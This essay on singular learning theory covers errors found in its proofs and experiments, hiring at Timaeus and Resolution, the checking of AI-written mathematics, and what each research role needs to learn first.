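| Uses the learning coefficient of the regret G at any local minimum w₀ | Uses that of G − G(w₀) | The volume definition, since G never gets close to zero near a suboptimal minimum |
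| Applies the formula at every local minimum | Requires relatively finite variance at suboptimal ones | Following the noise through the proof |
| Sampling rule climbs the regret and adds no random noise | Descends and adds noise | Familiarity with SGLD |
| Divides the sum by the total number of steps | Divides by the number of steps averaged | Arithmetic |

For a run of 1,000 steps that averages over the last 101, the old divisor would have made the estimate about ten times too small. The sampling rule was presumably a misprint rather than an error in the team's code.

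The condition on optimal policies also changed. The earlier version required only that an optimal policy almost always receive exactly the optimal return, which makes the score g, the shortfall from that return, almost always zero. But the proof relied on a lemma that g is almost always positive under an optimal policy. The lemma's argument fails when an extra function h in the general theory is zero, as it always is in reinforcement learning. A reader could have found the mistake by substituting h = 0, without knowing what a resolution of singularities is.

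Finding the right replacement is harder because the old condition is too weak. Suppose an agent can take a certain payment of 1, flip a fair coin for 0 or 2, or take nothing. It flips with probability w² and takes nothing with probability w⁶, where w is the only parameter. The only optimal parameter is w = 0, where the agent always receives exactly 1, so the old condition holds. Since flipping also pays 1 on average, the regret is w⁶, which gives λ = 1/6.

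The coin flips still add noise to the estimated regret. With n episodes collected under some other policy, the noise in the exponent of the posterior is of order √n w², compared with nw⁶ for the regret. Both are of order n^(1/4) when w is around n^(−1/8). At n = 10,000, this is about 10, while λ log n is 1.5. The noise can therefore be much larger than the term the theorem is supposed to identify.

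The revised condition excludes this example because a winning flip earns more than the optimal expected return. With only one parameter, we can see the problem without resolving any singularities, because w² shrinks more slowly than the square root of the regret, which is |w|³. But this comparison comes from the step in Watanabe's proof where he divides the noise by √K, so a researcher who had only memorized the free energy formula would have no reason to try it.

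### A gap in Watanabe's textbook

Elliott and colleagues also repaired an argument in Watanabe's 2009 textbook. The noise in the loss is a random function, and to show that it approaches a Gaussian limit, one must first show that it stays, with high probability, inside a compact set of functions. In a compact set, every infinite sequence has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set. Watanabe's argument bounded the size of the functions and wrongly treated the set of all functions within that bound as compact.

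That works for points in ordinary space, but not for functions. The functions sin x, sin 2x, sin 3x, ... all stay between −1 and 1, but any two of them differ by at least 1 somewhere, so no subsequence converges uniformly. The repair is to bound how quickly the random functions vary as well as how large they get, and then apply the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, a standard result in analysis. Rohan Hitchcock had pointed out both the gap and the repair.

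Watanabe's conclusion still holds, and users of the formula don't have to change anything. The gap is in his book's argument about the convergence of random functions, outside the chapters on resolution of singularities. The relevant training for finding it is graduate analysis or probability rather than algebraic geometry.

### Where geometry would catch the mistake

A calculation of λ can be wrong without any sign of it in the algebra. In the linear network with two 2 × 2 weight matrices, someone who stopped after the first blow-up would miss a case and report 2 instead of 3/2. A numerical estimate near 1.5 would raise suspicion in a model this small, but in a large one, the difference between the calculated and estimated values might look like sampling error.

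The same kind of mistake can go unnoticed in a method. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues found a flaw in the older two-variable procedure, and testing the procedure on cases where it does finish would not have revealed it. Furman and Lau couldn't tell how serious the mismatch in their benchmark was without the local coefficients that follow from Lehalleur and Rimányi's classification.

### Mistakes about samplers and gradient descent

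Algebraic geometry is no protection against a badly tuned sampler. Elliott and colleagues warn that SGLD with a constant step size is probably biased even after an infinitely long run, and leave the size of the bias as an open question. For an ordinary one-parameter bowl, one can work it out. If the step size is s and the bowl that the sampler sees, including the factor nβ, has curvature c, then the estimated learning coefficient tends to

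$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{1-sc/4}$$

When sc = 0.4, the estimate is 0.556 instead of 0.5, and running the sampler longer doesn't correct it. At sc = 4, the sampler no longer settles down. The calculation uses only the variance of a simple random process. Someone who had resolved many singularities but never tuned a sampler might trust the 0.556 because the run looked stable. They could also follow Furman and Lau's advice about adjusting the step size, which is backwards.

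Treating gradient descent as Bayesian sampling is a more basic mistake. *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor* postulates that the two are equivalent, cites supporting work by Mingard and colleagues, and calls formalizing the equivalence a key open problem. The first commenter under Erdil's post said without this qualification that gradient descent itself would prefer the origin.

For the loss a²b², gradient descent without noise does nothing of the kind. With very small steps, the weights follow

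$$\frac{da}{dt}=-2ab^2,\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=-2a^2b$$

so a² − b² never changes. Training that starts at (0.8, 0.5) ends at about (0.62, 0). It reaches the origin only if the two weights start with exactly the same magnitude, which has probability zero for a random starting point. Adding equal random noise in every direction changes the picture, because the parameter then tends to drift into the wider part of the channel near the origin, much as in Larsson's example. The noise in ordinary training is less regular, so neither case settles what a real network does.

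The commenter would have avoided the mistake by knowing that Watanabe's theorem is about the posterior, or by solving two differential equations, but not by knowing λ exactly at every point.

### The errors that leave no record

Catching most of these mistakes took only calculus, probability or careful substitution, but that doesn't show that geometric mistakes are rare. We know about an error only if someone noticed and reported it, and people notice the kinds of error they are trained to see. Far more readers of introductory posts can check an integral than a resolution of singularities.

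The sources are also biased. Blog comments overrepresent elementary mistakes because they preserve half-formed ideas that researchers would normally correct in private. Co-authors and reviewers have already removed many mistakes from published papers, and readers can seldom tell from the final text who caught them. Comparing the versions of the reinforcement learning paper shows what Elliott and colleagues changed, but not whether a geometer, a probabilist or an attentive student prompted the change.

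A fairer test would be to plant mistakes of each kind in a few papers and give the papers to readers with different training. The most useful mistake to plant would be a resolution with a missing case that changes λ by only a few percent, since a numerical check could easily miss it too.

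## What employers ask for and how people are trained

Nobody has run that test, so employers have to decide without it which mathematics to look for in new staff. Their advertisements are useful evidence because demanding a rare skill shrinks the pool of applicants. An employer who thought every researcher needed algebraic geometry would have a reason to accept a smaller pool.

### Timaeus's advertisements

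Timaeus appears to have been the main employer in this area until mid-2026. It posted at least five advertisements between July 2024 and April 2026.

| Date | Roles | Degree | Singular learning theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Two research assistants | Bachelor's "highly desirable" | Not required, but a plus |
| February 2025 | One research lead, two scientists, one engineer | PhD or equivalent experience for the lead, bachelor's for the others | In-depth familiarity not required |
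| September 2025 | One engineer | Bachelor's | In-depth familiarity not required |
| January 2026 | Scientists and engineers | Graduate degree or equivalent for scientists, bachelor's or equivalent for engineers | In-depth familiarity not required |
| April 2026 | Three scientists, one engineer, possibly a research lead | Graduate degree or equivalent experience for scientists, bachelor's or equivalent for the engineer | In-depth familiarity not required |

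In July 2024, Timaeus offered its assistants six-month contracts starting at $35 an hour. Applicants needed strong Python skills and about the level of machine learning engineering taught in ARENA, a training course for AI safety researchers. Knowledge of singular learning theory was a plus, and experience working with language models was "a major plus".

In February 2025, Timaeus asked its scientists for a bachelor's degree and a strong mathematical background. In September, it sought only an engineer. By January 2026, it expected scientists to have a graduate degree or equivalent. Over about a year, Timaeus raised the level of general training it asked of scientists, but it did not ask for more knowledge of singular learning theory.

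The most detailed advertisement is from April 2026, when Timaeus had about 20 people. It describes three kinds of scientist. The experimentalist needs enough theory to follow the direction of the research but mainly has to iterate quickly on experiments with models from toy size to more than 10 billion parameters. The theorist extends the mathematical foundations and must be comfortable proving theorems. The computational statistician improves the samplers, which Timaeus calls the "computational backbone" of its work.

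Timaeus mainly wanted "mathematical maturity" in its theorist, and preferred a PhD in mathematics, mathematical physics or theoretical computer science. It listed algebraic geometry as one of six backgrounds that its existing staff have, along with Bayesian statistics, information theory, statistical physics, optimization theory and learning theory. It required the statistician to have "deep expertise" in Markov chain Monte Carlo (the family of methods that includes SGLD), particularly in high dimensions, and to be able to tell whether a sampler has converged. Timaeus therefore insisted more on specialist knowledge of sampling than of geometry, which fits the trouble that Ji and colleagues had with SGLD.

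Timaeus's director of research, Daniel Murfet, is a geometer, and its scientists report to him or to a project's lead. An advertisement describes what an organization wants to add to the people it already has, so Timaeus's advertisement doesn't show that it could do without geometers. A new group with no geometer might need to hire one first and then write much the same advertisement for everyone else.

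The advertisements may also reflect a shortage of candidates rather than what the work requires. In 2024, Murfet could name only three people who worked on the theory and had a strong background in geometry, so requiring both would have left Timaeus with almost no applicants. An applicant could also be familiar with singular learning theory without knowing algebraic geometry, or the reverse. The advertisements show that Timaeus was willing to hire people who would learn the theory on the job, but not whom it hired or how much geometry those people learned afterwards.

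### Resolution and other employers

In June 2026, Timaeus's leaders and researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) founded a nonprofit to work on aligning superintelligent AI. It launched as Sequent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*), but its founders renamed it Resolution two weeks later because a formal verification startup already used that name. Irving writes in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that the new name comes from both a method of generating proofs in logic and resolution of singularities.

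The organization does not give algebraic geometry a special place in its plans. Resolution's *Sequent scale and automation* lists singular learning theory under learning theory, one of five areas the founders find promising. The others are scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves), heuristic arguments, game theory and the study of model personas. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Scientist* summarizes one of the organization's advertisements in similarly broad terms, listing learning theory alongside scalable oversight, complexity theory and research automation.

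Resolution has far more money than Timaeus's grant-funded contracts suggested a few months earlier. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) dates the announcement to the second week of July. The founders want 40 to 80 staff within two years but don't currently plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring. They acknowledge that this could reduce opportunities for early-career researchers. The assistants that Timaeus wanted in 2024 would find it harder to get hired, and more of the training will have to happen at universities, in fellowships or at home.

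There are a few other employers and funders.

- Gradient Institute employs Liam Carroll, whose introductory series taught many people the theory, in a post that Timaeus partly funds. He has a master's degree in mathematics and wrote his thesis on phase transitions in neural networks under Murfet. This is one of the few cases where the record shows who got a job, and he had studied the theory in depth first.
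- ARC, the Alignment Research Center, does theoretical alignment research but doesn't specialize in singular learning theory. Most of its staff start as visiting researchers, typically for ten weeks, and most successful candidates have a strong theoretical background in a subject such as mathematics, physics or computer science.
- UK AISI received more than 800 applications for alignment funding and chose 60 projects, in fields that include mathematics and learning theory. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, grants went up to £1 million, but the program has closed and a similar one is unlikely in 2026.
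- In April 2026 Timaeus was also launching a fellowship that would let tenured faculty contribute to its research and keep their university posts. A mentor profile on the site of a research training program, MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts (Resolution)*, gives launching or revamping a fellows program as a possible project for trainees, so Resolution may offer something similar.

There are so few employers that one organization's habits can look like a consensus. The people who wrote Timaeus's job advertisements now help run Resolution, so agreement between the two is barely independent evidence. ARC is more independent and also looks for general theoretical strength, but it does different work.

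### When AI systems write the mathematics

In its April 2026 advertisement, Timaeus said that AI assistants already did theoretical calculations, ran experiments and wrote code for its researchers, and that the main bottleneck had shifted from "execution" to verification and supervision. This shift could change what staff need to know. Timaeus therefore favoured applicants who had supervised graduate students or could direct AI assistants well. For theorists, it also counted experience with Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, as a plus.

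Timaeus gave no measurements to support the claim, but progress elsewhere makes it plausible. The founders of Resolution point to the Erdős unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, which frontier AI models recently helped disprove. In October 2026 OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was publishing 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include Lean proofs. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. The Next Web also reported that the manuscripts include a proof of a case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in algebraic geometry. If that proof is correct, AI systems can already produce new results in the field that singular learning theory borrows from.

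Some skills become less valuable when proofs are easy to produce. Checking a proposed change of coordinates, such as the one for the cusp, means substituting, factoring the result and computing a determinant, all of which a computer algebra system does instantly. Nobody needs to spend years learning to do such calculations by hand if an assistant can propose the substitutions and a program can check them.

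The program also has to check that the substitutions cover every case. As the network with two 2 × 2 weight matrices showed, a calculation can be correct at every step and still give the wrong answer because a case is missing. Since λ is the smallest of the candidates, leaving out a case can only make the answer too high or leave it unchanged. A supervisor doesn't have to find the resolution, but does have to know what a complete one looks like. A supervisor who knows this can ask the assistant for a sequence of blow-ups instead of a list of substitutions. Blowing up the origin in eight dimensions always gives eight standard patches, so a program can generate them all and check whether each one ends in a product of powers.

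Lean removes most doubt about whether a proof is valid, but the proof can still be of the wrong statement. Levine imagines a tool for proving inequalities that returns a correct formal proof of something weaker than the mathematician intended. In singular learning theory, for example, a formal proof that λ = 3/2 for the 2 × 2 network with a true function of zero would be correct, but 3/2 would be the wrong value for testing an estimator at a point where the local coefficient is 2.

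Assumptions create a similar risk. A team that wanted to formalize the free energy formula could take Hironaka's theorem as an assumption and have Lean check everything after it. But the assumption would be false if they wrote it as "there is always an invertible change of coordinates that turns K into a product of powers". A counterexample is a² + b², which is zero at a single point, whereas a product of powers in two variables that vanishes at the origin vanishes along at least one line. Hironaka's change of coordinates can collapse a whole line to a point, so it need not be invertible. One can prove anything from a false assumption, so Lean's check of the later steps wouldn't show that the formula is true. To catch the mistake, a reader needs to know exactly what the theorem states, but not how Hironaka proved it.

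Formalization is most practical when researchers can state the question cleanly. Levine describes how Duclaux and colleagues formalized a branch of game theory in which programs read each other's source code. An automated pipeline wrote some of the proofs. Much of developmental interpretability isn't in that form yet. For example, nobody has settled what it means for a stage in training to correspond to a jump in the posterior. The founders of Resolution suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and they warn that some of the mistakes models make will be very hard to catch. They add that even after a formal proof in this area, an experiment will still be able to increase their confidence, because their theories will be simplified versions of real training.

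A good checker also becomes more valuable as the amount of work to check grows. Suppose an assistant produces 200 calculations of λ, of which 20 are wrong. A reader who catches half of the mistakes leaves 10, and one who catches 90% leaves 2. If the assistant produces 2,000 calculations with the same error rate, and the readers keep catching the same share of mistakes, the first leaves 100 and the second leaves 20. The difference between them grows from 8 mistakes to 80.

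AI assistance probably lowers the value of knowing how to carry out a resolution of singularities and raises the value of understanding what the theorems assume and conclude. For someone who only runs estimators, it may lower the value of both, because an assistant can explain a theorem when needed. For a theorist, it becomes more useful to follow Watanabe's proof closely enough to see where it would fail, since an assistant can quickly write ten plausible extensions of the proof and someone has to notice which ones mishandle the noise. This could change if models become reliable at finding such mistakes. The same reasoning applies to conceptual work. Resolution's *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, an advertisement from September 2026, includes how to validate conceptual reasoning produced by models among its proposed research areas.

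### Two ways of teaching the subject

Timaeus's guide for newcomers, *Learn about SLT*, has separate theoretical and applied routes. The theoretical route is for people with a background in mathematics ("esp. algebraic geometry"), physics or statistical learning theory. The essential reading is Carroll's series and a set of pen-and-paper exercises by Zach Furman. Watanabe's 2009 textbook, which contains the full proofs, comes later, with the warning that it is "not an easy book to read". His later textbook, *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics*, takes some technical results from the first as given and covers true distributions that the model can't represent.

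The applied route is for people who know machine learning. They start with the paper by Lau and colleagues and a blog explanation of it, then move on to Furman and Lau's tests on deep linear networks. Next they try some example notebooks, read summaries of the main experiments, and estimate learning coefficients for their own models. An optional lecture gives intuitions for the learning coefficient. Someone can finish this route without seeing a blow-up, and possibly without calculating a learning coefficient by hand.

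This makes sense as a quick introduction, but the applied route leaves out some things that matter more to its readers than Hironaka's theorem. It includes Furman and Lau, whose advice about step size is backwards, but not Hitchcock and Hoogland's later comparison of samplers. The guide mentions the condition of relatively finite variance only under the theoretical route, in the notes on Watanabe's later textbook. It also treats LLC estimation as the main experimental technique and doesn't cover susceptibilities. By April 2026, Timaeus's two main research programs, spectroscopy and patterning, both depended on susceptibilities, so someone who had followed the guide would have trained for the job as it used to be.

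A 2026 course at KU Leuven in Belgium uses the opposite order. Windisch taught it in 13 weekly one-hour lectures from February to May.

| Lecture | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Motivation and Bayesian statistics |
| 3 | Schemes, analytic spaces and coherent sheaves of ideals |
| 4 | Resolution of singularities |
| 5 | Real log canonical thresholds, or learning coefficients |
| 6–8 | The free energy formula and its proof |
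| 9 | A Bayesian information criterion for singular models |
| 10 | Neural networks |
| 11–13 | Computing learning coefficients |

A scheme is a geometric object that keeps track of equations as well as their solutions. The equations w = 0 and w² = 0 define different schemes, although w = 0 is the only solution of both. This distinction matters in singular learning theory because K = w² and K = w⁴ are both zero only at w = 0 but have different learning coefficients. Algebraic geometers have good reason to start with schemes, but an experimenter can learn the same thing from these two functions without knowing what a scheme is.

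The order suits the audience, since the course is in a mathematics department and the first lecture includes the question "Why should I care as an algebraic geometer?" Even so, resolution of singularities gets only one hour, which is enough to learn what the theorem says and try a blow-up or two, but not to prove it. Students presumably take Hironaka's theorem on trust and then spend two hours on the proof of the free energy formula. In the last lecture, Windisch asks whether there is "any chance" of constructing a resolution explicitly. The course seems to aim at understanding Watanabe's argument, with some practice in computing λ, rather than at new results in algebraic geometry.

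Neither the guide nor the course includes evidence of how well its students did afterwards. A comparison would be fairly easy to run. One could teach half of a class the formula first and the other half the geometry first, then give both halves two incorrect estimates, one wrong for a geometric reason and the other because of the sampler.

In his September 2026 invitation to mathematicians, Levine asks them to consider which theorems would most help humanity to steer AI, and offers open problems in several fields that need no previous experience in AI safety. He divides the development of an AI system into five stages (define, measure, train, test and deploy) and thinks that mathematicians and other outsiders have most to offer at the first two. He arranges the survey by field so that readers can start from the mathematics they know rather than retrain as geometers. An algebraic geometer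 who accepts the invitation will probably need to learn Bayesian statistics and gain experience with training runs.

### What to learn first in each role

The following recommendations combine Timaeus's job profiles with what the proofs, experiments and mistakes show about where each kind of work can go wrong.

| Role | Learn first | Can wait |
|---|---|---|
| Research engineer | PyTorch and distributed training; how to test an estimator on functions with a known λ | The proof of the free energy formula |
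| Experimentalist | The volume definition of λ; the formula's conditions; local and global coefficients; curvature; signs that a sampler has failed | Zeta functions, schemes, constructing resolutions |
| Sampling statistician | SGLD and its variants; how the estimator follows from the free energy; why steep losses cause trouble | Everything about Hironaka's theorem except what it states |
| Theorist extending the formula | Watanabe's proof, especially the noise step; empirical processes | The proof of Hironaka's theorem |
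| Theorist computing exact coefficients | Blow-ups, Newton polyhedra and ideals, with many worked examples | Large-scale programming |
| Geometer new to the field | Bayesian statistics, training a small network, running the estimator | More geometry |

An experimentalist could learn the essentials in about two weeks. A good test is to explain why a²b² has the same learning coefficient at the origin and at (0, 1), although the curvature differs, and why an estimate of 2 can be correct for a network whose global coefficient is 3/2. Small examples are enough to answer both questions. Someone who plans to work mainly on susceptibilities can postpone these essentials and start with covariances and the singular value decomposition.

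The test for a theorist who wants to extend the formula is to find which step of its derivation fails in a setting where the formula does not hold. The case where the equally good fits form a circle is a useful exercise, because the treatment of the noise fails there and the resolution of singularities does not. A theorist who can see this without help is ready to judge a new condition, whether a colleague or an AI assistant proposed it.

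Engineers need the least theory, but they benefit from test cases with known answers. Running every new version of the estimator on w⁴, a²b² and a small deep linear network will catch many bugs that would go unnoticed in a language model. Engineers can look up the correct values, but someone else should confirm that each value applies at the point where the sampler starts.

Research leads have a harder job, because they have to recognize when a question needs someone else's expertise. Timaeus asked for people who can identify promising research directions and turn them into projects, and suggested that they have publications in areas such as machine learning theory, statistical physics, Bayesian statistics and interpretability. Algebraic geometry isn't on this list either. A lead who doesn't know it can do the job if the team has agreed in advance which kinds of claim need a second opinion.

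### When a team needs someone who can check the geometry

A team can track the local learning coefficient (LLC) of an attention head during training without anyone who can resolve a singularity. It needs someone with that skill if it decides to publish the exact learning coefficient of a small attention model as a benchmark. An error in the benchmark would mislead everyone who tuned a sampler to match it, whereas a wrong estimate usually damages only one paper.

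A team also needs a checker when it changes something that Watanabe's proof depends on, such as how the data arrive or what the loss measures. This checker must be able to follow the noise through the resolved coordinates, as Elliott and colleagues had to for reinforcement learning, but may never have to find a resolution. If the team accepts a resolution from an AI assistant, somebody has to confirm that it covers every case. If it accepts a formal proof that assumes a geometric theorem, somebody has to confirm that the assumption is true. For changes to the sampler, the model size or the inverse temperature (within its usual limits), the team needs a statistician instead.

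The checker doesn't have to be a full-time employee. Hitchcock and Hoogland, for example, consulted Simon Pepin Lehalleur, and a fellowship for tenured faculty would make such arrangements easier. Asking early matters more, because advice that changes what to measure, as Lehalleur's did, is much less useful after the experiments have finished.

A single checker can catch other people's mistakes but can't be relied on to catch their own. If others will rely on a coefficient, a second geometer should repeat the calculation, or the team should at least compare the result with a numerical estimate in the smallest interesting case. If neither check is possible, the team can still publish the value as an upper bound, provided the patches it did work out are correct.

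### The case for training everyone more deeply

The division of labour above works only if people know enough to ask for help. An experimenter who doesn't know that the local coefficient can exceed the global one won't bring a mismatch between them to the checker, and will instead keep changing the step size until the numbers agree. Wider training would also protect a team against losing its only geometer, and would let more people come up with ideas like Murfet's proposal to use degeneracy to divide a model's training into stages. Staff may also have more time to study as AI assistants do more of the routine work.

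The time required depends on how deep the training goes. Suppose everyone in an organization of 20 people took a course like the one at Leuven and spent three hours studying for each hour of lectures. That would take 52 hours each, or 1,040 in total, which is half a year of one person's work. An organization of Timaeus's size could spare that time, but staff who have never taken abstract algebra would need longer, and most of them would seldom use the material again. Training everyone to compute λ for new models would take far more time. If each person needed three years, about as long as a doctorate, the total would be 60 years of work.

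An experimenter who studies schemes and resolutions for 52 hours has less time to learn numerical linear algebra or sampling, where the known problems with current measurements mostly lie. Nobody has compared teams with different amounts of training, so it is impossible to say whether the extra ideas from geometry would make up for the lost time.

People probably gain most of their ability to notice problems in the first few hours of training. A dozen hours of worked examples per person would cover powers and products, the cusp, the 2 × 2 network, and one or two cases where the formula fails. For 20 people, that is 240 hours, or six weeks of one person's work. The organization could then train two people properly and have the rest bring them anything that resembles one of the examples. If its AI assistants produce exact coefficients faster than those two can check them, the organization should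 train more checkers before relying on the results.
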